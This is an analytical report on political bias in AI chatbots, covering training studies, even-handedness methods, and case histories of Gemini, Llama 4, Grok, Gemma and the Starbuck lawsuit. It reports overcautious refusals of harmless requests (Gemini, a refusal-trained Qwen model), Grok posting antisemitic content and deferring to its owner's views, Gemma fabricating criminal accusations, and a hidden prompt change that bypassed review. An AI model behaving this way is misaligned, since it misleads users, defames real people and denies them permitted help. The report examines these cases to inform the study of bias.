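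The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. One pair set a woman's right to choose an abortion against the view that abortion takes a human life. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the lean usually grew with model size.

Fulay and colleagues expected objective facts to produce no such lean, and they tested two explanations for it. The first was that the facts included political material. A search found such material in only about 2 per cent of one collection and less than 1 per cent of the others, and the researchers removed it before training. The second was that the models learned from wording. If false statements and right-leaning statements both use "not" more often, for instance, a model could give both lower scores. A much simpler model that uses only short runs of words showed a similar lean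 on the machine-written facts, but no clear pattern on the other three collections. Wording may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not most of it.

The experiment doesn't show that left-leaning views are closer to the truth. Fulay and colleagues trained no comparison models for another goal, so they can't tell whether training for truth produces more slant than other training. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones more appealing.

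The results by topic also fit poorly with the idea that the models had learned which side the evidence supports. If they had, climate change should have produced one of the strongest leans. In the models trained on facts, it did not stand out significantly. Their strongest left lean was on labour unions, where values matter at least as much as facts, and they preferred the right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty.

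There seems to be no direct replication. Later studies of chatbots differ on the effect of model size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models aligned more closely with left-leaning German parties, while *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that size made little difference among open models.

### Whether alignment makes a left lean inevitable

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, built a much broader argument partly on this result. Alignment here means training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. The argument has five steps:

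1. Most chatbots lean left.
2. The lean comes from post-training, not from the text the models first learned from.
3. Training for harmlessness rewards avoiding harm, treating groups fairly and including everyone, which are values that progressive politics puts first.
4. Training for honesty makes a model follow expert consensus, and denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right.
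5. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left, and researchers who call the lean a defect are arguing against alignment.

Hagendorff concedes that many studies of chatbots' politics use poor methods, especially multiple-choice questions, but is convinced by how many studies agree. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, objects that the multiple-choice format may have produced the political lean these studies found. Tam instead gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences, many of them political. Before post-training, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster for the American people. After post-training, it described the policy neutrally, and Tam found its responses to all 84 openings balanced.

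Tam's objection can't explain the whole lean, because liberals in the Berkeley survey approved of most models' open-ended answers more than conservatives did. But if Tam is right about Llama, at least one model went through alignment training without developing a visible lean in open-ended answers, which is evidence against the claim that such training must produce one.

The claim about post-training is partly right, since this training seems to strengthen a left lean that often exists already. *Only a Little to the Left* found that three families of open models were close to neutral before instruction training and moved left afterwards, although the measurements from before that training were very uncertain. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that models without this training already made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though milder ones.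 Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the pre-training text.

Harmlessness is the weakest part of the argument. Hagendorff acknowledges that a conservative might want a model to respect authority, loyalty and sacred traditions, and that developers left these values out of their alignment rules. If so, the lean results from the developers' choice of values, and a different choice could reduce it. People on both sides also care about harm. Opponents of abortion say that it harms a fetus, and supporters of tougher policing want fewer victims of crime.

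Hagendorff also cites research linking left-wing governments to lower inequality and better public health, and left-leaning people to greater openness. Even if these correlations hold for governments and people, they don't determine how an honest model should answer a question about tax.

The point about honesty is much stronger, since a model can't agree with both climate scientists and people who deny their findings. But it applies only to questions with factual answers, and rejecting any false belief that is more common on the left would move an honest model to the right. The results on climate change and labour unions cast doubt on Hagendorff's suggestion that Fulay and colleagues' models leaned left because they had learned to accept scientific consensus.

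Hagendorff concludes that real neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm. That may be true of a chatbot that treats every claim as equally good, but not of an even-handed one, which can still refuse to write a threat.

### Political Consistency Training

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to be even-handed. Most of them work at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They wanted to reduce cases where a model treats opposing subjects differently while appearing neutral. In their main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point attack on Christianity but said it couldn't help with a blanket attack on Islam "or any religion", and instead offered a short critique of certain laws and movements.

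To measure such differences, the researchers matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked each model, in five different wordings, to say that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, which produced 1,000 pairs of responses. An LLM grader scored Sentiment Consistency by comparing the two responses in each pair for uneven rhetoric, such as caveats for only one side. It scored Helpfulness Consistency by judging separately whether each response did what the user asked and backed it up with specific evidence.

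A model could score well on sentiment or helpfulness alone without being fair. If it hedged every answer, it would score well on sentiment because it treated both sides alike, but it would help nobody. A model that wrote enthusiastic propaganda for whatever the user requested would score well on helpfulness, even though each answer would be manipulative.

The name Helpfulness Consistency is slightly misleading, because the score is an average. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50 per cent, the same as a model that half-helps both. Only the sentiment score compares the two sides directly.

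The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score its responses. Half the prompts asked how good or bad a political position or figure was. The reward for responses to these prompts depended only on helpfulness. It ranged from −4 for gibberish to +2 for a well-supported answer that also addressed strong counterarguments, with a refusal scoring −2.

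The other half simply asked the model to tell the user about a topic. For each topic, Gemini had written one response with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant, and the grader judged where the new response fell between them. The reward multiplied a score for balance by a score for substance:

r = r_balance × r_substance

A response scored 4 for balance if it fell midway between the two slanted responses, 2 if it was moderately slanted and 1 if it was strongly slanted. For substance, a bare list of facts scored 0, a noncommittal answer scored 1 and an answer that reached a real conclusion scored 3.

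| Response to "Tell me about gun control" | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a reasoned conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Moderately slanted, with a reasoned conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, but concludes only that the debate continues | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a reasoned conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, but only lists facts | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores means that a model gets no credit for an empty answer. It gets more credit for a moderately slanted answer that reaches a conclusion than for one that avoids taking a position.

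The trained model beat every commercial model in the comparison on both scores.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
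| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 graded these results but was not the grader used in training, so the model did not score well simply by learning what its training grader rewarded. It also had the highest average score with three other graders, although its sentiment score fell to 45.2 per cent when DeepSeek's model graded it. On Anthropic's paired prompts, its even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude.

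The comparison still favours the trained model, because half its training prompts had almost the same wording as some of the test questions, an advantage the commercial models presumably didn't have. Its sentiment score is also far from perfect, at 61.5 per cent. That score would mean bias in about 39 per cent of pairs if all the bias the grader found was strong, or in about 77 per cent if it was all slight.

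Training also did better than prompting. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, its sentiment score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4. Part of that fall comes from how the researchers define helpfulness. Anthropic instructs Claude to end a one-sided essay with opposing views, and the grader marks down responses that discuss those views at length.

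The training changed the model's manner more than its apparent opinions. When the researchers made it choose between policy proposals, its score moved towards the centre after training, from −8.1 to −5.0, but stayed on the Democratic side. On the same scale, a simulated Joe Biden scored −9.4 and a simulated Mitt Romney +9.5. A developer can therefore make a model much more even-handed without first making its preferences neutral.

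Trained neutrality may not last through a long conversation. Tam found that Llama's post-training greatly narrowed an internal signal associated with party politics but did not remove it, and warns that a model that infers a user's party could become partisan again. Phan and colleagues tested only single requests, so they don't know whether their model would do the same.

### What happens to accuracy

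Phan and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy. Their graders reward dates, statistics, court cases and quotations but don't check whether they are real, so a small model could learn to raise its score by inventing them. This is a realistic danger, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments that training chatbots to be more persuasive made them less accurate.

The reward for balance could make a model less accurate, because the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing account of global warming isn't necessarily the most accurate account. The researchers partly guarded against this by listing false balance among the kinds of bias the grader should look for, and by telling Gemini to avoid incorrect claims when it wrote the slanted responses. They say the method doesn't change consensus positions, but they didn't test this.

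*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) tested ways to reduce bias in answers that a model writes from several politically slanted sources. Training one model on pairs of better and worse answers cut its overall bias score by two thirds, from 0.079 to 0.026, but coverage also fell by about half, from 0.447 to 0.228. Separate scores for left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist bias got slightly worse. The model seems to have reduced its overall bias largely by saying less. Such answers may contain no false statements, but they leave the reader less well informed.

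The AI company Writer reports a better outcome in its *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026). Its model gave both sides on 80 per cent of the Washington Post's questions and scored 80.6 per cent on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, compared with 81.5 per cent for the model Writer started from. This suggests that a model can become much more balanced than most of its rivals while staying about as truthful. The result doesn't show how training for neutrality affects truthfulness, because Writer's changes to the model may have had other aims. TruthfulQA is also a poor test of accuracy about politics, since Fulay and colleagues found political content in only about 2 per cent of it.

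Deliberately training a model to give false balance could also harm its behavior on other topics. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports experiments that trained models to state harmless falsehoods. The more strongly a model had rejected the false answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became, with signs of greater dishonesty and overconfidence. None of the experiments was about politics, and calling a settled question open is milder than stating a falsehood. But training a model to describe the cause of global warming as evenly disputed would also train it to contradict what it had learned, and if the effect carries over, the harm would extend beyond climate questions.

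### What happens to refusals

Phan and colleagues also left out harmful requests. Their training penalises refusals, and the model's refusals on Anthropic's test fell from 4 per cent to zero, but they don't report whether it became more willing to help with weapons or fraud. Their own test penalises some refusals that a developer might want. One of its 50 pairs includes the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes, and a model that declines to argue that Fuentes is good loses points.

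Making a model refuse fewer political questions can weaken its other safety limits, and xAI's looser instructions for Grok raised the same concern in 2025. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus altered three of Alibaba's Qwen models to answer more questions about sensitive subjects in Chinese politics. They counted evasive and government-aligned answers as refusals, then checked whether the models still refused 100 harmful requests.

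| Model | Political refusals, before and after | Harmful requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Large (80 billion parameters) | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| Small, reasons before answering (4 billion) | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| Small, standard (4 billion) | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues think the large model represents political and safety refusals separately, while the small ones barely distinguish between them. The large model's result is encouraging for commercial developers, but it came from the best of eight versions of the method. With the other seven, it refused only 81 to 92 per cent of harmful requests, so keeping safety limits intact took careful tuning even in a large model. The researchers did not check whether the new political answers were true.

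This makes the lack of a safety test in Phan and colleagues' study more important. Their model has 14 billion parameters, which makes it much closer in size to the models that lost some of their safety limits. Their method is different and may affect safety differently, but a developer that adopted it would need to test the model on harmful requests before release.

Training a model to refuse political manipulation can also make it refuse safe requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion. Refusals of these requests rose from 9 to 85 per cent, and unsafe responses to harmful requests on other subjects fell from 26 per cent to almost zero. But the model had mostly learned to refuse more requests of every kind, including 74 per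 cent of a set of safe requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 2 per cent.

In a related experiment, the researchers added harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones. For example, a request to explain postal voting might be paired with a request for messages that frighten people out of using it. Wrongful refusals of borderline harmless requests fell from 33 to 4 per cent, while correct refusals of harmful requests fell only from 92 to 88 per cent. For a developer worried about elections, this is a much better trade-off than refusing to discuss politics at all. The developer must still decide where persuasion becomes manipulation, which López-Ávila and colleagues describe as a value judgement.

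## Case histories: products changed or withdrawn after political complaints

A company facing a political complaint usually has to change a product that people are already using, and may have only hours to do it. Google and xAI had to do this in 2024 and 2025, while Meta tried to address the complaints in advance.

### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave the company's account of how it had tuned the feature. Google wanted to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. It also wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to produce people of more than one ethnicity, because Gemini has users worldwide.

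Gemini showed the same racial variety when users asked for historical scenes. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Brookings lists American senators of the 1800s among the inaccurate images. Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people.

American conservatives called the pictures a product of Google's "woke" agenda. Musk accused the company of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an Indian technology minister, said that Gemini might be breaking Indian law, according to Eastern Mirror (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the pictures went viral that week and that Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on Thursday, February 22. Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, published the explanation the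 next day.

Raghavan blames two faults. The tuning for variety made no exception for requests where variety would be wrong, such as those for people in a particular historical setting. The model also became far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it classed as sensitive. Raghavan writes that Google never wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group, and that a request for a white veterinarian with a dog should have worked.

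The tuning favored fair representation over accuracy, although the two aims hardly conflict here. A request for German soldiers in 1943 mostly has a correct answer about ethnicity, unlike a request for football players, and tuning that distinguished between them could have satisfied both aims. The American founders are such an obvious request that testing a short list of historical prompts would probably have exposed the fault before launch. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but did not say how much Google had done the first time.

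The pause stopped accurate pictures of people as well as false ones. Raghavan also recommended Google Search over Gemini for current events and "hot-button topics". Gemini's later refusals to answer election questions fit that advice, though Google may have had other reasons for them.

### Llama 4, April 2025

Meta changed Llama 4 before releasing it and openly described the change as political. At launch, it wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and that it aimed to remove bias from its own, as Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports. Meta blamed the lean on the training data available on the internet, but Gizmodo's *Meta says its latest AI model is less woke* points out that the company had not disclosed the data it used. Meta's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because post-training can add to a lean in the training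 text.

Meta also said Llama 4 refused less than 2 per cent of queries on debated political and social issues, compared with 7 per cent before, according to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*.

General complaints from conservatives that chatbots leaned left prompted Meta's effort to address such a lean in Llama 4. After the release, experts told Axios that Meta seemed to be catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI more than pursuing neutrality. 404 Media's *Facebook pushes its Llama 4 AI model to the right* objected that Meta was worried about a left-wing lean, whereas researchers had spent years documenting discrimination by race, gender and nationality in AI systems.

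GLAAD, an LGBTQ rights organisation, made a more specific complaint. In its tests, Llama 4's responses suggested "conversion therapy", which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, as something that some individuals explore. According to The Advocate, the responses described the practice as controversial but also recommended providers. A GLAAD spokesperson quoted in AI Magazine (2025) called this "both-sidesism" and said all major medical, psychiatric and psychological organisations have condemned the practice.

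If Meta's changes caused this false balance, its pursuit of neutrality made Llama less accurate and less safe. But GLAAD's result alone doesn't show that the changes were responsible, because the previous Llama might have given the same advice. Testing this would require asking that model the same question.

Other tests give little sign that Meta reduced the slant itself. Llama still leaned left when Brookings tested it in late 2025, and Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's test of even-handedness. Anthropic also found more refusals than Meta had reported, though the two companies used different questions.

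Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta, alleging that its AI had falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot on January 6, 2021. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled in August 2025 and hired Starbuck to advise it on "ideological and political bias". An adviser from one political side may notice faults that Meta's staff missed, but is less likely to notice answers like the one GLAAD found.

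### Grok in 2025

Grok gives many of its answers publicly on the social network X, where people tag the chatbot in posts to settle arguments. Musk advertised it as the most "based" chatbot, meaning the least influenced by liberal opinion, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describe most of the changes xAI made in 2025.

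| Date in 2025 | Change | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| February | Instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Grok avoided naming either man as a spreader of misinformation |
| May 14 | Instruction to give a specific response on a political topic | Remarks about "white genocide" in replies about baseball, animals and taxes |
| July 4 weekend | Permission to make "politically incorrect" claims; instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased | More conservative answers |
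| July 7 | Code update that brought back old instructions | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler |
| July 9 | Launch of Grok 4 | Searches for Musk's opinions before answering |
| July 11 | Instruction not to trust mainstream media blindly | Further moves to the right on many questions |

For about a day in May 2025, Grok responded to questions on unrelated subjects with comments about the false claim, promoted by Musk and Trump, that South Africa was committing genocide against white farmers. xAI soon disabled the instruction that had caused the replies. On May 15 it said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and circumvented its review of such changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company blamed the same change for a Grok reply that expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million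 Jews, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

Removing one instruction largely restored Grok's neutrality and accuracy, and a question about a pitcher's pay could again get an answer about baseball. IT-Online reports that xAI also promised constant monitoring and stricter checks on staff, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts for public review. The company had blamed a single employee for the February instruction too. Two such incidents in three months suggest that its checks were weak, whoever made the changes.

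In June, an X user objected when Grok answered that right-wing political violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He also asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included false claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

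The promised changes arrived over the July 4 weekend. Two months earlier, xAI's prompt had instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. xAI now instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The presumption of bias gave Grok a reason to discount media reports rather than just evaluate them independently. Fortune (2025) describes a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

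The New York Times measured the effect by running Grok with prompts from different dates and asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. With the prompt from May, Grok declined to judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from early July, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. This doesn't strictly contradict the answer Musk disliked, which concerned the number of deaths. But xAI had changed the prompt in response to a well-supported answer, and the new prompt produced a conclusion that Musk was more likely to welcome.

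On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages that linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with it, and referred to Grok as "MechaHitler". The posts drew wide condemnation, and xAI stopped Grok's public replies that evening, though people could still use it privately.

In an apology reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed a code update separate from the language model. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and lasted 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It revived old instructions that made Grok draw on users' posts, even extremist ones. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes an instruction describing Grok as "not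 afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users.

The dates partly support xAI's account. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific is 6 p.m. the next day in New York, about when Grok began to describe its posts as an error. Users had noticed more conservative answers before the update, but the worst posts came after it. The permission to be politically incorrect, added that weekend, may still have made things worse, since it pushed in the same direction as the old instructions. xAI withdrew that permission after the posts and restored it on July 15, so it evidently didn't consider the wording the main cause.

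Grok's safety limits failed in this episode, although xAI presumably never decided to give them up. It wanted a chatbot that deferred less to the media and did less to avoid giving offence. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. Feeding Grok extremist posts and checking its replies before each change would have been a reasonable precaution.

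**Grok 4.** xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, one day after the posts. The company had planned the launch before the incident and did not delay it. New faults appeared within days, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation of two of them. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the viral story about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. When asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it had none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company.

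xAI responded with the instruction to rely on independent analysis. It acknowledged that following Musk's views was not the right policy for a "truth-seeking AI" and said that it was also working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025). The surname fault shows why deleting bad posts may not end an incident. News coverage and jokes about the posts stayed on the web, where a chatbot with search could find them.

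### How much control the instructions gave xAI

xAI could easily change Grok's politics but couldn't control the change precisely. By July 11, its updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the New York Times' 41 questions, particularly those about government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

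Grok's answer to a single question could still reverse within days. On July 8, it said the number of genders was potentially infinite. On July 11, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

Researchers disagree about where the shift came from. Brookings thinks it most likely came from fine-tuning, a form of post-training. The New York Times' tests point to the system prompt, because the answers changed when reporters changed the prompt. The reporters also tested a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The prompt therefore explains a good deal of the slant in July 2025. Later versions could have acquired more of their slant in training.

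Before the antisemitic posts appeared, journalists could read the "politically incorrect" instruction in the prompts xAI had published after the May incident. Publication did not prevent the posts, and xAI said the instructions behind them came from old code. Published prompts are a good guide for outsiders checking the company only if the model receives no other instructions.

### Grok and GPT in the 2026 midterms

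Grok's politics caused less scandal in 2026, but its answers kept changing. By then, xAI had become a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceXAI. The version the Washington Post tested in June gave almost as many purely right-leaning answers as purely left-leaning ones. In October, a later version, Grok 4.7, chose Republicans nearly every time researchers made it recommend a candidate.

For the study, researchers at Convovo, a design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked the models through their developer interfaces whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 per cent. The two models agreed in under 10 per cent of races, but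 this adds little because party preferences that strong limit agreement to at most about 11 per cent.

GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so neither model was simply picking the likely winner.

Much of Grok's preference seems to have depended on web searches. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). With access, its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. They also included non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia. The model is still partly responsible, since it determines what to search for and how to weigh the results.

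The researchers also found extra instructions, hidden from users, in some of Grok's requests. This resembles the problem with the old code in July 2025. The extra text may be harmless, but nobody can judge a chatbot's neutrality from its published prompt if it also receives other instructions.

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect ChatGPT, which declined to tell users how to vote. SpaceXAI did not respond in time for TechCrunch, which first reported the study. OpenAI's objection is fair if the 97 per cent is taken as a measure of what ordinary users see, but it is less reassuring about the underlying model. According to a Ukrainian report on the study, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), Parikh later used simple prompts to get the consumer apps to make largely similar recommendations. Other companies also build products on the interfaces used in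 the test, and their users may not get ChatGPT's safeguards.

So the refusal in the apps protects most people from a partisan recommendation but doesn't remove the preference behind it. Parikh warns that the preference could influence answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. A refusal rule would not block those answers.

### Gemma and Senator Blackburn, late 2025

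The Gemma case began with a false answer, and neither side traced that answer to a particular change by Google. Gemma is a family of small models that Google lets other developers download and build into their own products. Google also offered it in AI Studio, a web tool for developers. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* notes that users had to state that they were developers. Google later acknowledged that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions.

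When asked whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape, Gemma generated a false claim that a state trooper had accused her during a 1987 election campaign, with links to supposed news stories about it. Blackburn's campaign took place in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated articles, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced by her office in *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025).

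Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and described Gemma's answer as part of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". She complained publicly on Friday, October 31 (Nusca, 2025, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*). Google announced that night that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. It kept the models available to developers through an API and said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool.

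Gemma had answered inaccurately before anyone complained, and Google responded to the complaint by restricting access to the model, which did not correct the answer. In her second letter, published by her office as *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn pointed out that developers had already copied the model into hundreds of other products. She called on Google to shut its models down until it could control them. A shutdown would also take away products that answer correctly, but she was right that removing Gemma from one website did not change the copies already downloaded. The removal did make it less likely that a member of the public would ask Gemma such a question and believe the answer.

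Google argued that all language models sometimes invent facts. Blackburn replied that Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent the accusation when asked the same question, and that Google must therefore know how to prevent it. The comparison is good evidence that Google could offer a safer model, but not that Gemma is politically biased, since Gemma is much smaller than Gemini and may invent more about everyone.

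To show bias, someone would have to ask Gemma the same question about many Republicans and Democrats of similar prominence and count the false accusations, a simple version of Anthropic's paired prompts. Without such a test, Blackburn's letters show that Gemma made a serious error about a conservative, but not that it makes such errors more often about conservatives than about other people.

### Starbuck's lawsuit against Google

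Blackburn had raised Starbuck's case at a Senate hearing shortly before writing to Google. Starbuck sued Google for defamation in October 2025, and the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026. The ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI made between August and October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and a false criminal record. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

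At this stage, Judge Adams had to assume Starbuck's account was accurate, so the ruling makes no finding about what happened. According to that account, Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck sent further letters in the summer of 2025, and the false statements continued until days before he sued.

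Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased its chatbot against people its executives disagree with. His evidence is the chatbot's own output, which he says confirms this. Google objects to relying on the chatbot's output about itself, since Starbuck's complaint is that the chatbot fabricates information. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge thought it premature to discount the possibility of such a bias.

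Google has the stronger argument here. A model that can invent a criminal conviction can also invent a corporate conspiracy, particularly if the user seems to expect one. A chatbot's description of its own instructions becomes useful when someone can confirm it. In February 2025, Grok's replies to users described an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, and an xAI engineer then acknowledged the change. If the case proceeds, Starbuck's lawyers may or may not find similar confirmation in Google's documents.

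### What the corrections fixed

Meta alone tried to correct a political slant before release. Google and xAI acted after users had found the fault.

| Case | When the company acted | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini images | About three weeks after launch, within days of the outcry | Stopped false pictures by stopping all pictures of people |
| Llama 4 | Before release | Unclear; fewer refusals, but one reported answer with false balance |
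| Grok, May 2025 | Within about a day | Removed irrelevant and misleading replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | After 16 hours | Ended the run of antisemitic posts; other answers kept moving right |
| Gemma | On the day of the senator's public complaint | No change to the model; fewer members of the public exposed |

Google made its fast corrections by turning off a feature and removing a model from a website, and xAI made its by deleting instructions. A company can make such simple changes in a day because they don't alter what a model has learned. They work well when a recent change caused the fault, as in May, because undoing it restores the earlier behaviour, but they work badly when the fault is in the model, as with Gemma, because there is no better version to go back to.

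Complaints are also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Gemini's pictures and Gemma's accusation were false, and the people who complained were right to do so, whatever they believed about Google's motives. Musk, however, complained in June 2025 about an answer that several studies supported. A company that treats both kinds of complaint as a sign of bias will correct some errors and introduce others. It could tell the two apart by checking whether the disputed answer is false, and then whether the model treats the other side the same way.

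Who complains may also matter. A senator's letter got a response within a day, and complaints from Grok's owner led to changes in its instructions within weeks. By Starbuck's account, he complained to Google for almost two years, but the false statements continued. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Google may dispute his account at trial.

These episodes are also a skewed sample of what goes wrong. Pictures are easy to share, and Grok makes many of its mistakes in public posts, while a slanted answer in a private ChatGPT conversation may never reach anyone else. Grok's long record partly reflects this visibility. When a developer catches a fault in testing and delays a launch, there is no public episode to record, so these cases may overstate how common corrections after release are.

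Some kinds of slant are unlikely to draw complaints. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The people with most reason to object live under those governments, and complaining in public can be dangerous for them.

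## United States procurement: rules on unbiased AI and the dispute with Anthropic

The federal government can write demands into its contracts when it buys chatbots, whereas Senator Blackburn could only urge Google to change its products. In 2025, the Trump administration began using contracts to demand neutral and accurate answers. It also demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, President Trump called the company "woke" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

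### The two Unbiased AI Principles

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025, saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), gives three examples of models it faults, without naming them. One changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, which matches images Gemini produced in 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

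Trump blames such faults on "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a common name for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. The order defines DEI in AI much more broadly, including suppressing facts about race or sex and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

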